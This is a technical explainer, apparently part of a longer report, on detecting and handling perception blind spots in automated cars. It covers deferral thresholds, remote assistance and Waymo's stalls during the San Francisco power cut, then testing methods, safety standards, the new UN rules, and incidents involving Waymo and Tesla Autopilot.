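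In later work on "learning to defer", Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018, *Predict Responsibly*) trained models to pass cases to an outside decision-maker, based partly on where that decision-maker does well or badly. For a car, this means replacing the constant $h$ with a separate estimate for each kind of situation, because a remote assistant looking at a dark, rain-covered camera image may be wrong in the same situations as the policy. The 2019 highway rule compared the two drivers' risks but left out $c$.

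### The probability that the rule needs

A blind-spot model does not estimate $p$. It estimates the probability $b$ that the observation is a blind spot at all. Let $r$ be the average share of encounters that are dangerous when it is one. The risk in one encounter is then

$$p=b\,r.$$

For the large white vehicle, $b$ might be 0.95. If one such vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, $p$ is 0.00095, below the threshold of 0.0015. By these figures, the car should drive on without asking, even though the observation is almost certainly a blind spot.

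Over 10,000 encounters, a car that never asks for help incurs a lower total penalty than one that always asks. The car that never asks will fail to make way for about ten ambulances, for a penalty of 10,000. The car that always asks will incur 10,000 for the questions and another 5,000 for about five errors by the helper, or 15,000 in total.

The result depends on $L$, however. If $L$ is 10,000 for blocking an ambulance, because a patient may die, the threshold falls to 0.0006 and the car should ask every time. An engineer therefore needs some idea of what the hidden danger is before choosing a threshold, and the recording of the supervisor's intervention may show it.

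When the feedback comes from corrections, the intervention rate $\psi_B$ from the Dawid-Skene algorithm is a rough estimate of $r$. But it is a single value for all blind spots, so if $\psi_B$ is 0.1, the car will treat the white vehicle as 100 times more dangerous than it is. It would be better to count encounters and interventions separately for each group of similar observations, if there is enough data.

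In the video games, $c$ and $h$ were both zero, so the best threshold was zero too. This helps explain why over-cautious maps did so well.

### Slowing, stopping and handing over

Besides asking for help or driving on as usual, the car can slow down. Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite a robot that moves slowly where it is uncertain and speeds up where it is confident. Slowing down is less of a burden than asking for help, but it leaves some of the risk in place.

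Suppose slowing costs 0.2 and halves the risk, with the other figures as before. The average cost of slowing is then $0.2+500p$, compared with $1{,}000p$ for driving on and 1.5 for asking. Slowing has the lowest average cost when $p$ is between 0.0004 and 0.0026. The car therefore needs two thresholds. It should start to slow when $p$ reaches 0.0004, which is below the 0.0015 at which it would have asked if slowing were not an option, and it should ask only when $p$ is above 0.0026.

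The table compares five fallbacks. The times for the first three assume gentle braking, at 2 metres per second squared, or gradual slowing.

| Fallback | Time it needs | When it is itself dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | About 3 seconds from 50 to 30 km/h | Fast traffic is close behind, or an ambulance needs the lane |
| Keeping more distance | About 10 seconds to add 28 metres by driving 10 km/h slower | Other cars cut into the gap |
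| Stopping at the roadside | About 14 seconds and 190 metres from 100 km/h, plus time to find a space | There is no space, so the car stops in a lane or junction |
| Asking a remote assistant | A fraction of a second for the signal, plus the wait and the answer | The car blocks traffic while it waits, or the answer is wrong |
| Handing over to a person in the car | Several seconds, sometimes more than 20 | The danger is close, or the person is distracted |

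Slowing down and keeping more distance help when a danger is hidden ahead, such as a pedestrian behind a stopped van. At half the speed, the car needs a quarter of the braking distance. Neither response helps much when an ambulance is behind the car, and slowing without pulling over could delay the ambulance further. The car cannot choose the right fallback from the blind-spot probability alone, because that probability does not identify the danger.

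Whether stopping is the most cautious choice depends on where the car stops. Engineers call a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash a "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation, should set a minimum standard for such states. A level 4 car must reach a safe state without human help, whereas a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith writes that level 3 is arguably the more accurate label for a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

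Handing over to a person in the car takes longer than many warnings allow. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when nothing was urgent. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.5 seconds when they had been monitoring the car and about 6 when they had been doing something else. People react faster in an emergency, but they can take the wheel before they understand the scene. Heavy traffic also makes takeovers slower and worse.

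These times rule out some combinations of monitor and fallback. The monitors that Liang and colleagues tested gave less than 1.5 seconds of warning on average, so the failure would already have happened by the time a typical driver took control. A car with so little warning needs to brake or steer by itself. The seven-second predictions from BMW's records would leave a typical driver a second or two after taking control, but not the slowest drivers.

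### What a remote assistant can do

A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to, so its operator employs people elsewhere who can look at the car's camera images and advise it. This remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes over the network.

Waymo's remote assistants advise the car but do not steer it, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. Waymo says it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide as of February 2026. It reports a median one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

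A question and its answer therefore spend 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4 to 7 metres. The remote assistant's thinking time matters more. If the assistant needs five seconds, the car travels about another 70 metres unless it slows down. Remote assistance suits a car that has stopped or can safely wait, but it is too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

Seven companies answered questions about remote assistance for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a critic of the industry's secrecy. None disclosed how often its cars need help. They reported average one-way delays of about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. The report found no federal standard for an acceptable delay. Remote assistants normally only advise the car, but Tesla's can also drive it at up to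 10 mph.

Several companies said that cars are often designed to pull over when they can't reach an assistant in time. The senator's office points out that this assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without help. That may not be true if the car asked for help because it couldn't interpret the road around it.

All seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. In the cost rule, $h$ counts errors of this kind. The car's own check on the advice therefore can't be treated as a guarantee. The check is weakest in an aliased state, because a car that cannot sense the danger has no basis for rejecting an answer that overlooks it.

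One incident can't show how large $h$ is. Operators could measure it by giving assistants recorded scenes, including rare ones, with known answers. Outsiders could judge the combined risk only if operators published how often cars ask for help. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, similarly argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the question is whether the robotaxi and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

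### The San Francisco power cut

The cost rule treats each question separately, but cars share a limited number of helpers. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars could recognise a dark signal, so this was not strictly a blind spot, but the outage showed what can happen when a whole fleet becomes cautious for the same reason.

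Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) says the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage also caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests out of caution early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller.

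Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first signals failed at about noon, but requests did not rise well above their usual volume until about 5 pm. Cars waited at junctions because Waymo had designed them to stay put until an assistant answered. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm.

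The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and over 96% of them ended when the car drove on by itself. The area had only 829 cars, so some must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled". Waymo says some of the stops had causes other than a breakdown, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA also reports at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car manually.

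In one of those stops, a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Another car kept a fire crew from reaching an active fire, and a third held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. The agency counted 42 incidents involving automated cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that the city did not design its records to measure such incidents and that the power cut itself caused many delays.

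Waymo's hotline for reporting blocked roads was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. San Francisco's mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported.

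The backlog does not explain every incident. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, more than two hours before requests surged. Most of the incidents the city recorded came between 6 and 8 pm, when Waymo had stopped offering rides but cars already stuck still had to get off the road.

Fortune (2025) quoted Koopman, who called the problem an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. That is a fair description of the queue, but the cars were designed to wait in a junction until they got an answer, so the operational failure is hard to separate from a software failure.

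### Why caution can fail at scale

For example, suppose 50 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 100 a minute. At 90 requests a minute, they keep up. If a power cut raises the rate to 120, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes six minutes to reach an assistant.

If each minute of waiting in a junction adds 2 to $c$, the cost of asking, a six-minute wait raises $c$ from 1 to 13 and the threshold from 0.0015 to 0.0135. A car with a 0.5% risk should then ask on a normal day but not during the power cut. This calculation leaves out the delay that each new request causes for the cars behind it in the queue. Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants answered could matter too. He suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may cause worse delays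 than a shortage of staff alone.

Giving the car a second fallback for when the first is slow would be better than raising the threshold, which would still mean accepting more risk at the junction. For example, after 30 seconds without an answer, the car could pull over beyond the junction if that is safe, or stop before the next junction. The company could also stop sending cars into the area as soon as requests begin to rise.

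Waymo's changes partly follow this logic. Sudden increases in requests about dark signals now trigger an internal alert. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout. This gives every car there more context, so one person can supply information that hundreds of cars would otherwise request separately. Marking a region works only for dangers that staff can recognise and describe, and there might be no label yet for an unfamiliar kind of roadworks.

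At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives also described a system for prioritising problems, according to SFCTA. They declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders cannot tell how large a surge in requests for help the company could handle. SFMTA asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with the size of the fleet. Smith raised a harder case, in which the power cut also takes down the wireless network. Remote staff could not help then, so the car would need a fallback that works without them.

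Engineers should test a blind-spot model's thresholds against the help requests expected from the whole fleet. A false-alarm rate that looks harmless for one car can overwhelm the helpers if many cars raise alarms at once. Snow or an unusual road layout could set off the same flag in hundreds of cars within minutes.

### Showing people why the car acts

A warning leaves a person in the car little time to react, so it would help if they could anticipate a mistake before any alarm. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) introduced a system for this, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. The group, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, included Julie Shah, who had worked on the blind-spot studies. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in September 2026.

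CW-Net is a classifier inserted into the middle of a neural-network planner. It converts the planner's internal data into concepts people can understand, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The planner's final stage uses those concepts to choose a path. A display shows the same concepts to the person in the car, so the explanation they see is part of how the planner reached its decision rather than produced afterwards. According to MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million labelled examples. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that adding CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1%.

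The researchers tested CW-Net on a private track in a real Motional car with a safety driver and an experimental planner that had known gaps. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there.

The second case is closer to a blind spot. The car always stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed the planner was accounting for the cyclist. But the "close to cyclist" concept stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen unsafe paths and that a backup braking system had stopped the car each time. According to MIT's account, the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. Tomov, one of the researchers, explains more precisely that the car did detect the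 cyclist, but the planner did not use that information.

Anyone who recorded only whether the car stopped would have approved its behaviour every time. A blind-spot model trained on those approvals would have wrongly predicted that the planner could be trusted near cyclists, when only the backup system could. Engineers who collect corrections should therefore record which part of the software produced each action.

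The researchers also ran two online studies. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that one involved nine Motional experts and 30 people without that expertise. The second, with 99 participants after attention checks, compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering. It used recordings made on public roads in Las Vegas while a person drove the car. In both studies, people predicted the car's behaviour better with the explanations, including during surprising events in the second study.

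The researchers have not yet shown that better predictions lead to safer takeovers, that the explanations reduce crashes, or that they arrive early enough for a driver to intervene. The participants in the online studies were not responsible for a moving car. The safety drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and the display could distract them. CW-Net also sometimes misclassifies concepts, so a low value may reflect an error by the classifier rather than the planner.

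The display can reveal a blind spot only if it includes the relevant concept. A driver who sees a cyclist on the road but a low "close to cyclist" value on the screen can take the mismatch as a warning. If an ambulance were behind the car and the display had no concept for emergency vehicles, the screen would show nothing unusual.

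## How can a blind-spot model be checked before deployment?

The usual test of a classifier, on recordings kept out of its training data, can mislead engineers about a blind-spot model, because both sets tend to come from the same cars, roads and supervisors. If no ambulance appeared on those roads, the test data will show driving on in front of a large white vehicle as safe. The test will then count a warning about this danger as a false alarm and give a perfect score to a model that misses it.

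Ramakrishnan and colleagues had a complete list of blind spots to compare their model with because they had put the dangers in their video games themselves. Nobody has such a list for a real road, so tests before deployment can cover only dangers that somebody has already found or deliberately created.

### What to measure

A model can have high recall and very low precision when blind spots are rare. Suppose one observation in 10,000 is a blind spot, and the model flags 90% of blind spots and 1% of safe observations. In a million observations, it flags 90 of the 100 blind spots and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe observations. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct. If the model evaluates one observation a second, it produces about 36 false alarms an hour and one correct flag every three hours.

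The table shows how far the false-alarm rate would have to fall, with recall fixed at 90%:

| Safe observations flagged | Flags that are right | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 36 an hour |
| 0.1% | 8% | 3.6 an hour |
| 0.01% | 47% | 1 every 2.8 hours |
| 0.001% | 90% | 1 every 28 hours |

For comparison, Liang and colleagues allowed their monitors to flag 5% of safe frames. Flags in successive seconds often come from the same encounter, so the driver may notice fewer separate alarms than one would expect from the table.

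If a car can't tell ambulances from other large white vehicles, a perfect blind-spot model would flag them all, even if only one in 1,000 is an ambulance. Its precision would be 100% if engineers count blind spots but 0.1% if they count dangerous encounters, so they have to decide which to count before they test the model.

A model's calibration is easier to check when it predicts dangerous encounters than when it predicts whether an observation is a blind spot. For dangerous encounters, engineers collect all the moments to which the model assigned a risk of about 1% and see whether the policy's action was unacceptable in about 1% of them. They can't do the same for blind spots, because an observation can still be one however many times the policy's action there has been approved. The original pipeline adjusted only its threshold, so its scores would probably fail either check.

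Good calibration isn't enough to make a model useful. If one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, a model that gives every moment a risk of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish dangerous moments from safe ones.

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on the fallback. With firm braking, at 5 metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h can stop if the warning comes at least 1.4 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. At 100 km/h it needs 2.8 seconds, so a two-second warning is enough in town but too late on a motorway. An average warning time can hide missed warnings, since an average of two seconds may mean two seconds every time, or four seconds half the time and no warning the other half.

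The measure closest to what a developer needs is the risk that remains when the car flags a fixed share of states, such as the 1% that its remote assistants can handle. Suppose a test contains 90 minor dangers, each with a risk score of 1, and 10 severe ones, each with a score of 100. One model flags all the minor dangers and none of the severe ones, so its recall is 90%, but 92% of the total risk remains. Another flags all the severe dangers and only 20 of the minor ones, so its recall is 30%, but only about 6% of the risk remains. If both models flag the same share of states overall, the second is much better despite its lower recall.

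### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a model flags every blind spot in a test. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, and the number of cases limits how high it could be. If the miss rate is $m$ and the $n$ cases are independent, the chance of no misses is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-m)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

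If a blind-spot model misses none of 300 test cases, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on its miss rate. A single miss in 300 raises that bound to about 1.6%.

Independent cases are hard to collect. Three hundred video frames of one ambulance count as one case, and 300 recordings of the same ambulance station count for little more. The 1% bound also depends on the mix of cases. If the 300 cases consist of ten examples each of 30 kinds of danger, the bound holds only if all 30 kinds are equally common on the road. For any one kind, no misses in ten cases is still consistent with a miss rate as high as 26%.

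Collecting 300 confirmed cases can also take a very long time. If a car makes one check a second and one observation in 10,000 is a blind spot, it encounters 300 blind spots in about 833 hours. But a supervisor can confirm a blind spot only when the policy's action is unacceptable. If that happens in one encounter in 1,000, confirming 300 cases takes about 833,000 hours. The confirmed cases will mostly be the more common dangers, so the test will provide little evidence about the rarest ones.

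### Withholding situations and hiding features

To test a blind-spot model on unfamiliar situations, engineers can withhold a whole class of them from training, such as every recording with an emergency vehicle. If they split the recordings at random instead, the training data will include some emergency vehicles, and the model can score well by recognising a danger it has already learned.

If only the driving policy trains without the class, the test measures whether supervisors' feedback is enough to reveal the blind spot. If the blind-spot model also gets no feedback about the class, the test measures whether the model can predict a new kind of danger from the kinds it has learned. This is much harder, so scores will usually be lower. The test becomes too easy if similar classes remain in the training data, for example if engineers withhold ambulances but leave in fire engines.

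*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* created errors in classifiers by leaving certain kinds of examples out of their training data. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues trained an image classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The classifier could separate the two by colour alone, and it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. For two sets of short texts about films, the researchers removed sub-groups of one class from the training data. They also trained a classifier on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books.

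Of these tests, the one on book reviews is the most like driving in a new city, because nobody chose what would be missing. The other tests are limited because people can withhold only the classes they can name. A developer can withhold twenty classes in turn and report both the worst and the average result, but a danger nobody has thought of may be unlike all twenty.

Another test deliberately hides a feature from the policy. If a car's software can recognise ambulances, for example, engineers can train the policy without that input and use the complete system as the supervisor. They then know exactly which real situations look the same to the policy, and can count every miss. The two video-game tests worked this way. On a car, one sensor can supervise another. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that lidar, which measures distances with laser light, registers three-dimensional shape but not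 colour, while a camera does the reverse.

The score depends largely on which feature engineers hide, because a blind-spot model can learn only from inputs that correlate with the danger. Engineers should therefore also hide a feature that is unrelated to the remaining inputs. The model should then do no better than guessing. If it does better, another input probably contains information about the hidden feature, such as the output of a siren detector that they forgot to remove.

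Engineers can hide only features that the car's sensors record, so a hidden-feature test cannot show how well the model works for features that no sensor records.

### Simulation and silent running

Closed-loop simulation lets engineers test what happens after the blind-spot model flags a situation, because the car's response changes what happens next. If the car brakes for a flagged van, the simulator calculates whether the car behind stops in time. Recordings can't show this because the recorded car doesn't respond to the flag. Engineers can run the same routes with and without the blind-spot model, then compare crashes, needless stops and requests for help.

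Testing in a simulator can reveal problems that no accuracy score would. In Flappy Bird, for example, one of the maps was worse than no map. But a simulator without ambulances can't test how the car drives around them.

The model can also be tested on real roads, where testers don't control the situations it encounters. A human drives while the policy and the blind-spot model run in the background, and the software records what each would have done. Developers often call this shadow mode. It gives a realistic false-alarm rate, because safe and dangerous situations appear in their natural proportions and the sensors get dirty as they would in service. It can also show whether flags are concentrated in one district or one kind of weather, which a company needs to know before it decides how many remote assistants to employ.

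Silent running is much weaker evidence about misses, because it has the same gaps in coverage and the same ambiguous mismatches as demonstrations.

Engineers could have people review a random sample of the moments that the model left unflagged, but the sample would have to be very large to rule out rare dangers. If reviewers found the policy's intended action acceptable in all of 3,000 such moments, up to one unflagged moment in 1,000 could still be dangerous, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. For a model that checks once a second, that is up to 3.6 dangerous moments an hour. To show that there is no more than one dangerous unflagged moment in 1,000 hours, reviewers would have to check nearly 11 million moments and find none that were dangerous.

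### Searching for confident errors on a budget

When random checks would require too many labels, engineers can label the cases where errors seem most likely. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed such a search for classifiers in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. It requires only the classifier's predictions and confidence scores, so it works without access to the model's internals or training data.

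The search covers cases that the classifier has put in one chosen class with high confidence, above 0.65 in the experiments. For a blind-spot model, that class would be "safe". The software sorts these cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description. One group of images showed white chihuahuas, another white cats and a third brown dogs.

The software then chooses a group and draws a case from it at random, and a person supplies the right label. It begins with one case from each group. After that, it adds each group's average payoff so far to a bonus that is larger for groups it has sampled less, and picks the group with the highest total. The bonus stops it from abandoning a group after one unlucky draw. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while playing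 them.

Unlike a slot machine, a group runs out of errors as people find them, so older results become less informative. If group $i$ started with $N_i$ cases, and the search had drawn $n_i(j)$ of them by step $j$ and $n_i(t)$ by the present step $t$, the result from step $j$ gets the weight

$$\frac{N_i-n_i(t)}{N_i-n_i(j)}.$$

If a group has 100 cases and the search has drawn 50 of them, a result from when it had drawn only 10 is given a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56.

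Lakkaraju and colleagues found that the grouping concentrated the errors. Entropy, which measured how evenly the errors were spread across the groups, was about 32 to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. On the images, the whole method came closer to the best possible search than did random sampling, picking the cases least like the training data, or picking those with the lowest confidence. The search soon moved away from white cats, which the classifier had learned, and kept sampling the dogs.

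Conditions in the experiments were far easier than they would be on a road. People labelled 20% of the cases in the search. A thousand hours of driving, checked once a second, produces 3.6 million moments, so labelling 20% of them would take 720,000 labels. In the image test, a query scored 0.8 if it found an error and lost 0.2 if it didn't, so the total score was positive only if more than one query in five found an error. A developer looking for rare dangers would have to accept thousands of queries that find nothing for each one that finds a danger.

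The method also assumes that errors cluster, and it does no better than random sampling when they occur evenly across the groups. Engineers need a separate random sample to estimate the miss rate. If the method finds 40 misses in 1,000 queries, the true rate is probably well below 4%, because the search concentrated on cases where misses were more common. Once engineers have trained the model on the errors they found, they also need new test cases.

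### A guarantee on misses, and its conditions

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold so that the miss rate stays below a limit, whatever kind of model produced the scores. Engineers collect $n$ confirmed blind-spot cases that the model did not train on, and rank them by the model's score. To miss at most a share $\alpha$ of future cases, they set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where

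$$k=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor,$$

and the car treats any score at or above it as a flag. The brackets mean rounding down.

With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, $k$ is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The model misses the new case only if it lands in one of the lowest five places, and there is a 5% chance of that. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 cases, and a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999.

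The guarantee applies to the miss rate averaged over all the sets of cases that the engineers might have collected. With 300 cases and the threshold at the lowest score, that average is at most 1 in 301, or 0.33%. An unlucky set would produce a threshold with a higher miss rate. By the rule of three, the engineers can be 95% confident only that their own threshold has a miss rate of no more than about 1%.

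The method does not limit false alarms. If the scores are pure noise, a threshold that misses 5% of blind spots will also flag about 95% of safe driving. Many monitors instead use conformal prediction to limit false alarms. FIPER (2025), the robot monitor that combines novelty with uncertainty about the action, sets its thresholds from a small number of successful runs. This limits how often it interrupts a robot that would have succeeded, but not how many failures it misses.

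The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from the same roads would meet this condition, but driving data often doesn't, because each moment depends on the last and on who is driving.

A new place breaks exchangeability if its dangers look different. A threshold based on white ambulances may be too high for yellow ones, because the model gives them lower scores. A new version of the driving policy also breaks exchangeability, because it may handle the cases where the old one failed and fail in others. Adding the blind-spot model can change the data too, since a car that slows down in flagged states will reach different situations from one that doesn't.

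Engineers can collect new cases after each change, but they will have few at first, when the old guarantee no longer holds. Recalibration also cannot account for a kind of danger that nobody has confirmed yet, because the known blind spots are then a poor sample of future ones.

### What standards ask for

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, so it applies to the ambulance example. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and give evidence that the unknown ones pose an acceptably small risk. They set the numerical target themselves and have to justify it.

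UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that would show if part of the argument was wrong. For a blind-spot model, one indicator could be the number of justified interventions per 1,000 hours in states the model had not flagged. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles, including their training data, testing and monitoring in use.

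None of these documents sets a minimum recall for a blind-spot model, and following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* gives separate guidance for level 3 and level 4 systems, covering design, testing and the period after deployment. It exempts systems already in use or under development when it was published.

### The new UN rules

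In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, and monitor the cars' performance after release. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety-relevant data.

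The rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report carried by GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A developer who relies on a blind-spot model would therefore have to justify its miss rate in the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, test tracks and real roads as sources of evidence under the version of the rules for countries such as the United States.

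The forum put the rules into two treaties with different legal status. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. The UN sent it to the members on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026). It was therefore not yet in force in late 2026, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the number of members at 62, so 13 objections would stop the regulation. All the members who voted in June supported it.

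Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains the same rules under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. The regulation does not bind carmakers directly. Each country should begin to bring some or all of it into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency will take comments until 31 July 2027 and that possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and advanced test methods.

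Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements for level 3 and level 4 cars. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) adds that the drafting had finished and the approval process had begun by June. The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, 2022) and last revised them in March 2026.

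These UN rules do not cover driver assistance. Separate UN rules require drivers using assistance systems to watch the road and the system at all times, so the driver remains the main check on blind spots.

Regulators are still discussing what to require for unknown situations. In October 2026, Japan proposed a review of end-to-end driving systems because their decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce and trace after an accident. Governments and companies broadly agreed that Regulation No. 185 could apply to these systems without treating them as a special case, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but the handling of unknown scenarios was still under review. The United Kingdom also found that the regulation gives no specific method for assessing some of its requirements.

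Monitoring after release could find some of what the tests missed. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers will have to report critical and significant occurrences. The European Commission has tested simple indicators on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. Neither indicator would necessarily detect a car that held up an ambulance behind it without coming close to anything.

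An update to the driving policy can move its blind spots and invalidate the old threshold, so the blind-spot model needs new tests before the update reaches the road. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that companies manage AI through audited processes for data, testing and model changes, which would avoid a new approval for each update. This would let companies repair faults quickly, but their own processes would have to require the new tests.

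## Which blind spots have appeared in automated cars on public roads?

Automated cars have failed more than once in several kinds of situation. Teslas using driver assistance hit emergency vehicles parked on highways, and Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Some of these errors probably happened because the car couldn't tell two situations apart. In others, the car detected what mattered and still did the wrong thing. Both kinds of error are blind spots under the formal definition, but they need different remedies.

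### A hidden officer and a flooded road

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 show the difference. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped for an officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of Waymo's filing. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the car lost sight of the officer and adds that Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November.

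Without the officer in view, the junction looked like any other clear junction, where the car should drive on. If the software kept no record of the earlier signal, this blind spot was a case of perceptual aliasing, and a short-term memory would remove it.

The flooded road was a different kind of error, in which the car detected the hazard but its fallback was too weak. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, but only slowed down and kept going.

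As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. That suggests the first restrictions were too narrow.

### Stopped emergency vehicles

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Eleven cars using it had hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) removed one of these crashes and added six, for a total of sixteen between January 2018 and January 2022. Some involved road maintenance trucks. The file lists 15 injuries and one death.

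Three of the added crashes had happened before the investigation began, but NHTSA learned of them only later, from crash reports and from Tesla's answers to its questions.

All sixteen crashes were on controlled-access highways. In the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, almost three times the warning that a car at 100 km/h needs to stop with firm braking. The car's collision warning came on in most of the crashes, but only immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact.

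This may be a case of aliasing. According to a news report on the website techyes, experts told Wired in 2018 that driver-assistance systems probably ignore most stationary objects, because otherwise they would react to roadside signs and buildings. The report also quotes a warning in Tesla's manual that its cruise control may not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph when the car ahead moves out of the way.

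If the software discarded stationary objects, it would have treated a fire engine parked in the lane much like a roadside sign. But in most of the crashes the car gave a late warning, so some part of it had detected an obstacle. NHTSA's published files do not show what information Autopilot was using a few seconds earlier, so they don't establish whether it failed to recognise the obstacle or recognised it and failed to brake.

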